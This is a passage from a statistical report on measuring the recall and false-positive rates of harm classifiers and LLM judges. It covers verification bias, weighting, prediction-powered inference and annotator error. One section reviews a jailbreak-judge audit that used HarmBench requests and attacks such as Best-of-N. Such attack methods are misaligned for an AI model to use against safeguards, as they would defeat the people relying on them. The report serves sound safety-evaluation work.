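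*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill. A test has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Doctors check everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, so they find all 80 of the cases the test caught but only 2 of the 20 it missed. From the checked patients alone, recall appears to be 98% (80/82) and the false-positive rate 53%. Precision is still correct, at 47%, because it depends only on patients who tested positive.

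Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales each group up to its full size:

recall = n₁h₁ / (n₁h₁ + n₀h₀)

Here n₁ is the number of texts the system flags and n₀ is the number it doesn't, and h₁ and h₀ are the harmful shares of the labelled texts in each group. In Alonzo's example, n₁h₁ is 170 × 80/170 = 80 and n₀h₀ is 830 × 2/83 = 20, which gives the true recall of 80/(80 + 20) = 80%. Replacing each h with 1 − h gives the false-positive rate.

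The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 patients with chest pain, in which doctors had checked the diagnosis for 63% of those who tested positive and 7% of those who tested negative. The correction lowered recall from 74% to 24%.

The correction is valid only if, among texts with the same verdict, a text's chance of being labelled doesn't depend on whether it is harmful. A team breaks this rule if its labels for unflagged texts come from user complaints. People complain mostly about harmful texts, so h₀ would be much too high and the corrected recall much too low.

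The team also needs some labels on unflagged texts. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, repeat the advice to check a random share of them. The paper extends the correction to three tests by treating each combination of results as its own group, and applies it to a prostate cancer study that didn't follow this advice. Of 221 men who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The corrected recalls were close to the uncorrected ones, but this is weak reassurance because the correction used one man, who wasn't chosen at random, to represent the other 220.

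### When few misses turn up

Even with a random sample, the correction is unreliable if the sample contains only a handful of missed cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008) show this in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, using an invented study of 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. The uncorrected recall is 50/55, or 91%, and the corrected recall is 57%. If the biopsies after a normal scan had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected recall would be 77%, and if they had found only 1, it would be 87%.

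Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people, a tenth of them ill, and a test with a true AUROC of 0.75. Doctors checked 10% of the people, mostly those with high scores. In five runs on the same 5,000 people, differing only in who was checked, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, or from nearly useless to good. Over 2,000 runs, the average was close to the true value, but the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained that value only 77% of the time. They calculate that checking 10% of the 5,000 people in this way gave about as much precision as checking everyone in a group of 100.

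Checking more people helped, but only because it turned up more missed cases. When 60% were checked in the usual pattern, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. When 60% were checked but almost none of those checked had low scores, this fell to 67%. A labelling team should therefore judge its corrected recall by the number of missed harmful texts it has found, not by the total number of labels. If it has found fewer than about five, it would do better to report the range of recalls that the exact interval allows than a single corrected figure.

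### An audit that labelled only flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most prominent case of selective labelling in research on harm classifiers and judges. It concludes that automatic judges of jailbreaks do barely better than chance. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and used five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then scored all the responses with a fine-tuned judge from StrongREJECT and sent human labellers only those that scored above 0.5.

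The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid for another 4,272, which makes 6,642. Labellers rated each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with the request, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of the paid labellers' harmful-or-harmless verdicts. The counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper prints the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%, which is the wrong way round for these counts.)

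Only 22% of the responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged were harmful. This measures the judge's precision directly, and selecting responses by the judge's own flags doesn't bias it. It is the most useful result in the paper, because a study that counts successful attacks with this judge could greatly overstate them. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless response. In one of the paper's comparisons, it went from the highest success rate to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. The 22% depends on the mix of attacks and models. The 6,642 responses also answer only 100 different requests, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent responses would.

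The claim about chance comes from a different analysis, which used a subset of 2,746 responses with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each model and attack. The researchers tested four other systems on it: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The paper calls them LLM judges, but they are models trained for safety work, and most or all would count as harm classifiers in this report. Average accuracy was below 60%. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much, since JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

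The same HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test. The paper attributes the drop to attacks and models that differ from those the classifiers were built for. That may be part of the reason, but the selection alone would lower accuracy. The StrongREJECT judge had already removed the plain refusals, which any system gets right, and left the harmless responses it had wrongly rated harmful, which other systems were likely to get wrong too.

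The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the team labelled only the 1,890 texts that the classifier flags, of which 900 are harmful and 990 are harmless. The judge flags 820 of the harmful texts and 198 of the harmless ones, so its recall would appear to be 91% instead of 85%, and its false-positive rate 20% instead of 0.5%. If the two systems shared more of their false alarms, the judge could easily look no better than chance on these texts while still classifying nearly all other texts correctly.

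The audit therefore supports the claim that a second system can't reliably filter out the StrongREJECT judge's false alarms. It can't show any system's recall or false-positive rate over all responses, because the researchers labelled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. For the same reason, multiplying by precision corrects an attack's success rate for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the judge missed. The researchers chose not to label the unflagged responses because almost all would have been refusals. Labelling a random sample of a few hundred would still have given a rough estimate of how many weren't refusals.

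The researchers also offer a subset of 41 of the 100 requests, on which the systems are more accurate (70%). They chose the subset by accuracy on these same labels, so the higher accuracy is probably partly due to luck.

### Labelling some groups more heavily than others

A team can label different groups of texts at different rates if it records the rates and weights the results. If it labels one text in 50 from some group, each labelled text stands for 50. With π for the probability that a text gets a label, the estimate is

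recall = sum of 1/π over labelled harmful texts that the system flags / sum of 1/π over all labelled harmful texts

This is inverse-probability weighting, which is valid if the team knows every π and none is zero. The Begg–Greenes correction is the special case in which examples are grouped by the system's verdict and each π is the share of its group that got labels.

Weighting lets the team label more of the texts where missed harm is most likely. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged texts score just below the classifier's threshold, and these include 60 of the 70 harmful texts that both systems missed. The team could label half of these 2,000 texts and only one in 100 of the other unflagged texts.

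| Group | Texts | Labelled | Weight | Harmful texts found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems disagree | 1,199 | 1,199 | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| Both flag | 1,018 | 509 | 2 | 410 | 820 |
| Neither flags, score near the threshold | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Neither flags, low score | 95,783 | 958 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 990 harmful texts. The classifier caught 80 + 820 = 900 of them, so its estimated recall is 90.9%. This plan uses 1,958 labels on unflagged texts, about as many as the plain random sample of 2,000, but it reduces the standard error of the estimated number of missed harmful texts from about 58 to 32.

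The last row is still a problem because it contains 10 harmful texts and the team has a 90% chance of finding none of them. If the team does find one, the estimated total rises by 100 and the classifier's estimated recall drops to 83%. If it finds none, there could still be up to about 300 harmful texts in that group, by the rule of three. Weighting improves the typical estimate, but a team that wants a guarantee still has to label thousands of texts that look harmless.

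### Combining human labels with automatic ones

A third model can label every text at little cost, and people can then label a random sample to correct it. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, called prediction-powered inference. To estimate the share of texts that are harmful, the team calculates

share = average automatic label over all texts + average of (human label − automatic label) over the sample

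The second term measures and removes the third model's bias. GLIDE's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, applies the method to R-Judge, a set of 568 records of AI agents at work. People had marked 52.5% of the records as unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge, marked 65.5%, so the correction term would average −13 points. Without it, the judge's verdicts gave narrow intervals that rarely contained the true share.

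With the correction, 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts were as precise as 157 human labels alone. This result came from the best of three versions, which divided the human labels among five types of application according to how much the results varied within each type.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a more general estimator that allows different labelling rates for different texts. For each text, the team computes

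h = f + (L/π) × (human label − f)

where f is a prediction of the human label from the automatic one, and L is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not. The average of h over all texts estimates the harmful share. With equal rates this is the same as prediction-powered inference, and with f set to zero it is inverse-probability weighting. Alonzo gives the version for recall, which is the sum of h over the texts that the system flags, divided by the sum over all texts.

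Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it is right in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. The team sets the probabilities itself, so a poor third model only makes the estimate less precise. This requires the team to draw the sample for human labelling at random, with the same probabilities it uses in the formula. The team also shouldn't tune the third model on that sample, because the model would then look more accurate there than elsewhere.

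Kim's planning formula shows how many human labels the method saves. If a study would need n* human labels on their own, N automatic labels and n human ones give the same precision when

1/n* = (1/N) × ( 1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²) )

R² is the squared correlation between the human labels and the predictions. n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), however large N is. The next table uses the formula to find how many human labels, combined with 2,000 automatic labels, give the same precision as 200 human labels alone.

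| Automatic labeller | R² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's example | 0.70 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on R-Judge | 0.35 | 135 |
| Classifier in the running example, base rate 50% | 0.80 | 44 |
| Classifier in the running example, base rate 1% | 0.42 | 121 |

Kim assumed the R² of 0.70, and the value measured on real safety labels was half that. In the running example, the saving also shrinks when harm is rare, because false alarms then make up a large part of what the classifier flags. Kim warns that a small pilot study may overestimate R², which would leave the main study with too few human labels.

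Collecting more human labels where the third model is least reliable helps a little. In Kim's calculations, this reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 12.9% when R² was 0.8 for one group of texts and 0.1 for the other, but by only just over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. The reduction is greater when the group that the third model predicts well makes up most of the texts.

These figures are for estimating the share of texts that are harmful. The gain for estimating recall depends on whether the third model can detect harmful texts that both systems missed. If it misses them too, the team will again find such a text only if its random sample includes one.

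### Testing a failure rate against a limit

Sometimes a team doesn't need an estimate and only wants to show that harmful responses from a chatbot are rarer than some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this with a large set of responses labelled by a judge and a small set labelled by people. The small set provides estimates of the judge's recall and false-positive rate (FPR), which convert the limit into the share of responses that the judge would flag if the true rate were exactly α:

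converted limit = FPR + (recall − FPR) × α

With a limit of 2% and the judge in the running example, this is 0.5% + 84.5% × 2%, or 2.19%. The chatbot passes if the judge flags clearly fewer responses than that. At a 5% risk of passing a chatbot that is over the limit, "clearly" means at least 1.645 standard errors, where the squared standard error, with c for the converted limit, is

c(1 − c)/n(judge) + α² × recall(1 − recall)/n(harmful) + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n(harmless)

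Here n(judge) is the number of responses that only the judge labelled, and n(harmful) and n(harmless) are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labelled set. The last two terms account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. A team that leaves them out treats those rates as known, and will pass too many unsafe chatbots.

The method isn't always better than ignoring the judge and testing the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues prove that, when both sets are large, it has more power only if

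(recall − FPR)² > ( α² × recall(1 − recall)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ) / ( R(1 − R) )

where R is the chatbot's true failure rate. For the judge in the running example the left side is 0.71. With a limit of 25% and a true rate of 15%, the right side is 0.44, so the judge's verdicts help. With a limit of 2% and a true rate of 1%, the right side is 1.00, and the team would do better with the human labels alone, even though the judge's false-positive rate is only 0.5%.

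Feng and colleagues tested the method on two sets of toxic or hateful comments and one of chatbot responses. The share of unsafe systems that passed stayed near the intended 5%. Prediction-powered inference usually had more power, but their method shows why a judge is or isn't good enough. They describe the error control as guaranteed, but their theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the sets grow, and they accept that the approximation is less reliable when failures are rare. A team with very few harmful examples should use the exact methods for small counts.

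### Using a compared system as the labeller

The automatic labeller shouldn't be one of the systems under comparison unless human labels are used to correct it. If the classifier's verdicts on the 100,000 texts served as the labels, the classifier would have a recall of 100% and the judge 54%. With the judge's verdicts as labels, the classifier's recall would be 76% and the judge's 100%. Claude Sonnet 5 had this kind of advantage in the comparison by Liao and colleagues.

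There is little point in using the classifier or the judge as the labeller. Human labels on a random sample would remove the bias, but the labeller would still add no information, because the team already has both systems' verdicts. A third model adds some information, and should preferably come from a different developer than the judge, since related models may make the same mistakes. People still need to label a random share of the disagreements to correct for the third model's errors.

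## Errors and disagreement in the reference labels

All the sample sizes so far assume that the reference labels are right. But people misread texts, click the wrong button and interpret guidelines differently. Labelling more examples in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. How much these errors bias the results depends on how rare harm is and whether the errors are related to the systems under test.

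### Random slips when harm is rare

Suppose annotators label 100,000 random texts, of which 1% are harmful, and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless texts as harmful, independently of how the two systems classify them. The 990 mislabelled texts are then almost as numerous as the 1,000 that really are harmful. The classifier in the running example flags 900 of the truly harmful texts but only about 10 of the mislabelled ones, so its measured recall is 910/1,990, or 45.7% instead of 90%. The judge's measured recall falls from 85% to 43.0%, and the gap between the two shrinks from 5 points to 2.8.

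In general,

measured recall = q × recall + (1 − q) × FPR

where q is the share of examples labelled harmful that really are harmful. Here q is about 50%. On a balanced test set, the same error rate leaves q at 99%, and the team would measure recalls of 89.1% and 84.2%, which is close to the truth.

Randomly mislabelling harmful texts as harmless matters much less than the reverse error. If annotators miss a random tenth of the harmful texts, the systems still catch 90% and 85% of the harmful texts labelled correctly, and their measured false-positive rates rise by less than 0.1 percentage points.

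A study can also end up too small if some texts are wrongly labelled harmful. If the team stops at 343 texts labelled harmful, only about 172 of them will really be harmful, and the study's power will drop from 80% to about 55%. To keep 80% power, the team would need about 620 texts labelled harmful.

The repair that needs the fewest extra labels is to recheck only the texts labelled harmful. A random sample of 34,300 texts would contain about 680 of these, half of them labelled wrongly. If two more people check each one and the majority decides, only about 7 of the 340 wrong labels remain, and the measured gap returns to 4.9 points. This takes about 1,400 extra labels, compared with 68,600 for two more opinions on every text. It works only if people make mistakes independently. If a text is misleading, all three may make the same mistake.

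Rechecking matters most where one label stands for many texts. In the weighted sample in the previous section, each label on a low-scoring text that neither system flagged counted 100 times. If 1% of those 958 labels wrongly marked a harmless text as harmful, the estimated number of harmful texts would be too high by almost 1,000.

### Errors shared with one system

Random labelling errors usually shrink the measured difference between two systems, but errors that the labels share with one system can reverse it. Suppose a model from the judge's own family drafts the reference labels and makes the same mistakes as the judge. People then correct the drafts but miss a fifth of the mistakes. The judge makes 645 mistakes per 100,000 texts, so 129 of every 100,000 labels are wrong. The table shows the effect of these errors and the effect of repeating a fifth of the classifier's mistakes instead.

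| Reference labels | Classifier's measured recall at 1% | Judge's measured recall at 1% | Classifier's lead at 1% | Classifier's lead on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90.0% | 85.0% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1% of harmless texts mislabelled at random | 45.7% | 43.0% | 2.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Repeat a fifth of the judge's mistakes | 86.4% | 88.8% | −2.4 points | 3.4 points |
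| Repeat a fifth of the classifier's mistakes | 93.2% | 75.0% | 18.2 points | 5.9 points |

At a base rate of 1%, the judge ranked ahead of the classifier when people overlooked 129 of its mistakes, but 990 random labelling errors left the classifier ahead. The ranking reverses once people overlook more than about 13% of the judge's mistakes, compared with about 60% on a balanced set.

A classifier gains the same kind of advantage when its training labels come from the same annotators or guidelines as the test labels. If those annotators habitually mark crime fiction as harmful, the classifier learns to flag crime fiction, and those flags count as correct on the test set. Gao's classifier may have had this advantage on the HarmBench validation set.

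High overall agreement with human labels doesn't rule the problem out. Labels with those 129 errors would still have a kappa of 0.94 with the correct ones. That is about the same as the 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 5's labels in the study by Liao and colleagues. (Harm was common in their test set, so Claude's advantage there was probably smaller.)

Adding more examples or more annotators of the same kind won't fix a shared error. The team needs people who had no part in labelling the training data, and who see no draft labels, to relabel a random sample of the examples where the classifier and the LLM judge disagree. Each label they change switches which system is counted as correct, so the team can see whether the original labels favoured either one.

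### More examples or more annotators

A team with a fixed budget can pay one person to label each example, or pay several people per example and label fewer examples. For yes-or-no verdicts, the team can use Connor's formula to find which option is better. When the two systems disagree, a wrong label counts the wrong system as correct. If a share e of labels is wrong at random, a true lead of δ is measured as δ × (1 − 2e) on average, while the rate at which the systems disagree stays the same. The next table assumes a disagreement rate of 11%, a true lead of 5 points and a majority vote among the annotators.

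| Annotators per example | Each wrong 10% of the time: examples | Labels | Each wrong 20% of the time: examples | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 538 | 538 | 957 | 957 |
| 3 | 386 | 1,158 | 549 | 1,647 |
| 5 | 356 | 1,780 | 440 | 2,200 |

Using one annotator per example takes the fewest labels at both error rates. Extra annotators help when examples are limited. With only 400 suitable examples and a 10% error rate, a team can reach 80% power with three annotators per example but not with one. More annotators also bring the measured lead closer to the true lead. With one annotator who is wrong 10% of the time, a true lead of 5 points measures as 4 points.

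*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which isn't about harm, reached the same conclusion with real ratings. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) simulated test sets of 1,000 examples, each with five human scores between 0 and 1. They also simulated two systems. One drew its scores from the same distribution as the humans, and the other's scores were off by a random amount on each example, up to a limit that ranged from 0 to 0.7. For eight measures and six ways of resampling, they compared the p-value from a single test set with the true one, which they calculated by drawing thousands of new test sets. Variation among the scores for the same example strongly affected the p-values.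 The choice of measure and resampling method mattered most when the two systems were close.

Wein and colleagues reject McNemar's test for such comparisons, partly because the human scores vary as well as the systems' outputs. For yes-or-no verdicts, this objection applies only in some designs. It applies if the same three people label everything, because their individual tendencies affect all the examples together, much as a training seed does, and McNemar's test doesn't account for this. If different people label each text, these tendencies average out across examples, as a judge's random flips do. One remedy is a bootstrap that resamples annotators as well as examples. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a version for examples labelled in batches by the same people.

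In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar simulator to real datasets, including 107,620 comments rated for toxicity and 3,057 tweets rated for offensiveness, with five ratings each. They then fixed the total number of ratings, at 2,500 for instance, and varied the number per example. When they measured each system's average distance from the mean human score, using more raters on fewer examples gave lower p-values. They suggest that as many as 100 raters per example could be worthwhile. Even with 1,000 examples, a significant result on this measure required at least 25 raters per example, or 25,000 ratings.

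The result reversed when Homan and colleagues counted only which system came closer to the human mean on each example. Extra raters make that mean more precise but rarely change which system is closer, so adding examples helped more than adding raters. Yes-or-no verdicts resemble this second measure much more than the first. Each simulated system also gave as many responses per example as there were raters, so part of the gain from more raters came from averaging out the systems' randomness. A trained classifier normally returns the same verdict every time, so it would not gain from this averaging. A team comparing yes-or-no verdicts therefore has no reason to adopt the figure of 25 raters.

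### The alternative annotator test

Accuracy against a majority vote is hard to interpret when annotators often disagree, because individual annotators don't always match the majority either. An accuracy of 80% may be worse than a typical person's on one task and better on another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual annotators. The test has four steps:

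1. Leave out one annotator. On each example, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with the person left out.
2. Calculate the share of examples on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε (epsilon), which allows for the judge being cheaper.
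4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. They ask for at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 examples are usually enough, or 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1.

These numbers are small because the margins are wide. By the non-inferiority formula in the section on paired comparison, comparing two equally good systems that disagree on 11% of examples takes 68 examples with a margin of 10 points and 756 with a margin of 3. With a wide margin, a judge can pass the test while being noticeably worse than a person.

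The test measures something different from accuracy. On a task with 16 types of relation between two words, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed despite matching the majority only 39% of the time, because people also disagreed often. When the task was to pick the better of two conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but failed to beat a single annotator, even with a wider margin.

The basic test is unreliable when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a judge that never flags anything ties with the annotators on nearly every text and passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose weighting examples with the rarer label more heavily. But if only one of 100 examples is harmful, that example gets half the total weight, and by their formula the 100 examples carry as much information as about four. A team that uses the test on harm should therefore raise the share of harmful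 examples in the set first.

Passing also doesn't show whether the judge is better than a classifier, since both could pass. Calderon and colleagues compare judges by averaging each judge's share from step 2 over all annotators. On tasks with categorical labels, this ranks judges in nearly the same order as accuracy does, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. McNemar's test is still the right test for choosing between two systems.

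The original test needs the same annotators to label all the examples, which large labelling projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program draws three human labels for each example, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how well the three labels agree across the test set. The judge passes if it is clear that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. In simulations with 100 examples, 88% of judges that were more accurate than the humans passed, as did fewer than 5% of less accurate judges. These figures come from a task with four possible labels, and yes-or-no labels need more examples.

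Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. With the best prompting technique for each, models passed the test in 95 of 201 cases. On one large hate-speech dataset, no model passed. They warn that the test can't detect errors that a model shares with the annotators, so the reversal described earlier can still happen when a model passes.

### Cases on which people reasonably differ

Annotators sometimes disagree without either of them making an error. For example, two careful people may differ on whether a joke about an ethnic group is harmful. Researchers dispute how to treat such texts in a test set.

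One option is to have an expert or a panel choose a single label for each text. This suits a filter, which has to block the text or let it through, and a company that wants to know how well each system follows its written policy. The review also catches labelling mistakes. Omar and colleagues accept a similar argument for most uses of human labels, since training or testing a model requires one target per example. The drawback is that the adjudicator's opinion becomes the standard, and another adjudicator's labels might favour the other system.

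Some researchers prefer to keep the distribution of votes. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing annotators to choose one answer discards information. An annotator who finds both Yes and No reasonable may choose out of habit, and a judge with the opposite habit is then scored as wrong for a reasonable answer. The paper recommends letting annotators select every answer they consider reasonable. In a case study with five commercial models and a public set of toxic comments, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the judge selected by the paper's method. That figure assumes the paper's definition of good performance, so it won't persuade someone who thinks each text has one correct label.

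Keeping individual votes can also preserve minority views. Calderon and colleagues point out that in hate speech, the one annotator who notices the offence often belongs to an underrepresented group, and a majority vote erases their label. Omar and colleagues found a related problem in a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. Four models passed their test against all the annotators together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels on that set was only 0.20, the lowest level at which they recommend using the test.

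A compromise is to report results with and without the contested cases, so readers can see whether the ranking depends on them. However, the result without them is based on far fewer disagreements between systems, because systems tend to disagree on the same texts that people disagree on.

The running example shows the downside of each choice. Suppose a fifth of the harmful examples are contested. The two systems disagree on 30% of the contested examples and 6.25% of the clear ones, so the overall disagreement rate is still 11%. In both groups, the disagreements split 8 to 3 in the classifier's favour. On contested examples, each annotator has a 60% chance of voting "harmful".

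| Treatment of contested examples | Measured lead | Harmful examples to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicate to one label | 5.0 points | 343 |
| Collect five votes and score each verdict by the share that agree | 2.8 points | About 630, with 3,150 votes |
| Leave them out | 2.8 points | About 760, of which about 610 count |

Leaving out the contested fifth of the examples more than doubles the number the team has to collect. If it collects only 343, the comparison without contested cases has about 47% power, so losing significance there doesn't show that the lead came from the contested cases.

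A team with a written policy should usually adjudicate disagreements between labellers, because its filter has to apply that policy. It should also keep the individual votes, which take little space to store and allow the other two analyses later. A researcher who claims that one kind of system recognizes harm better has no such policy for settling disagreements, and should plan for the larger samples.

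The team should decide which examples count as contested from the annotators' votes alone, before it looks at the systems' verdicts. If it dropped the examples on which the systems disagree, it would have no differences left to compare.
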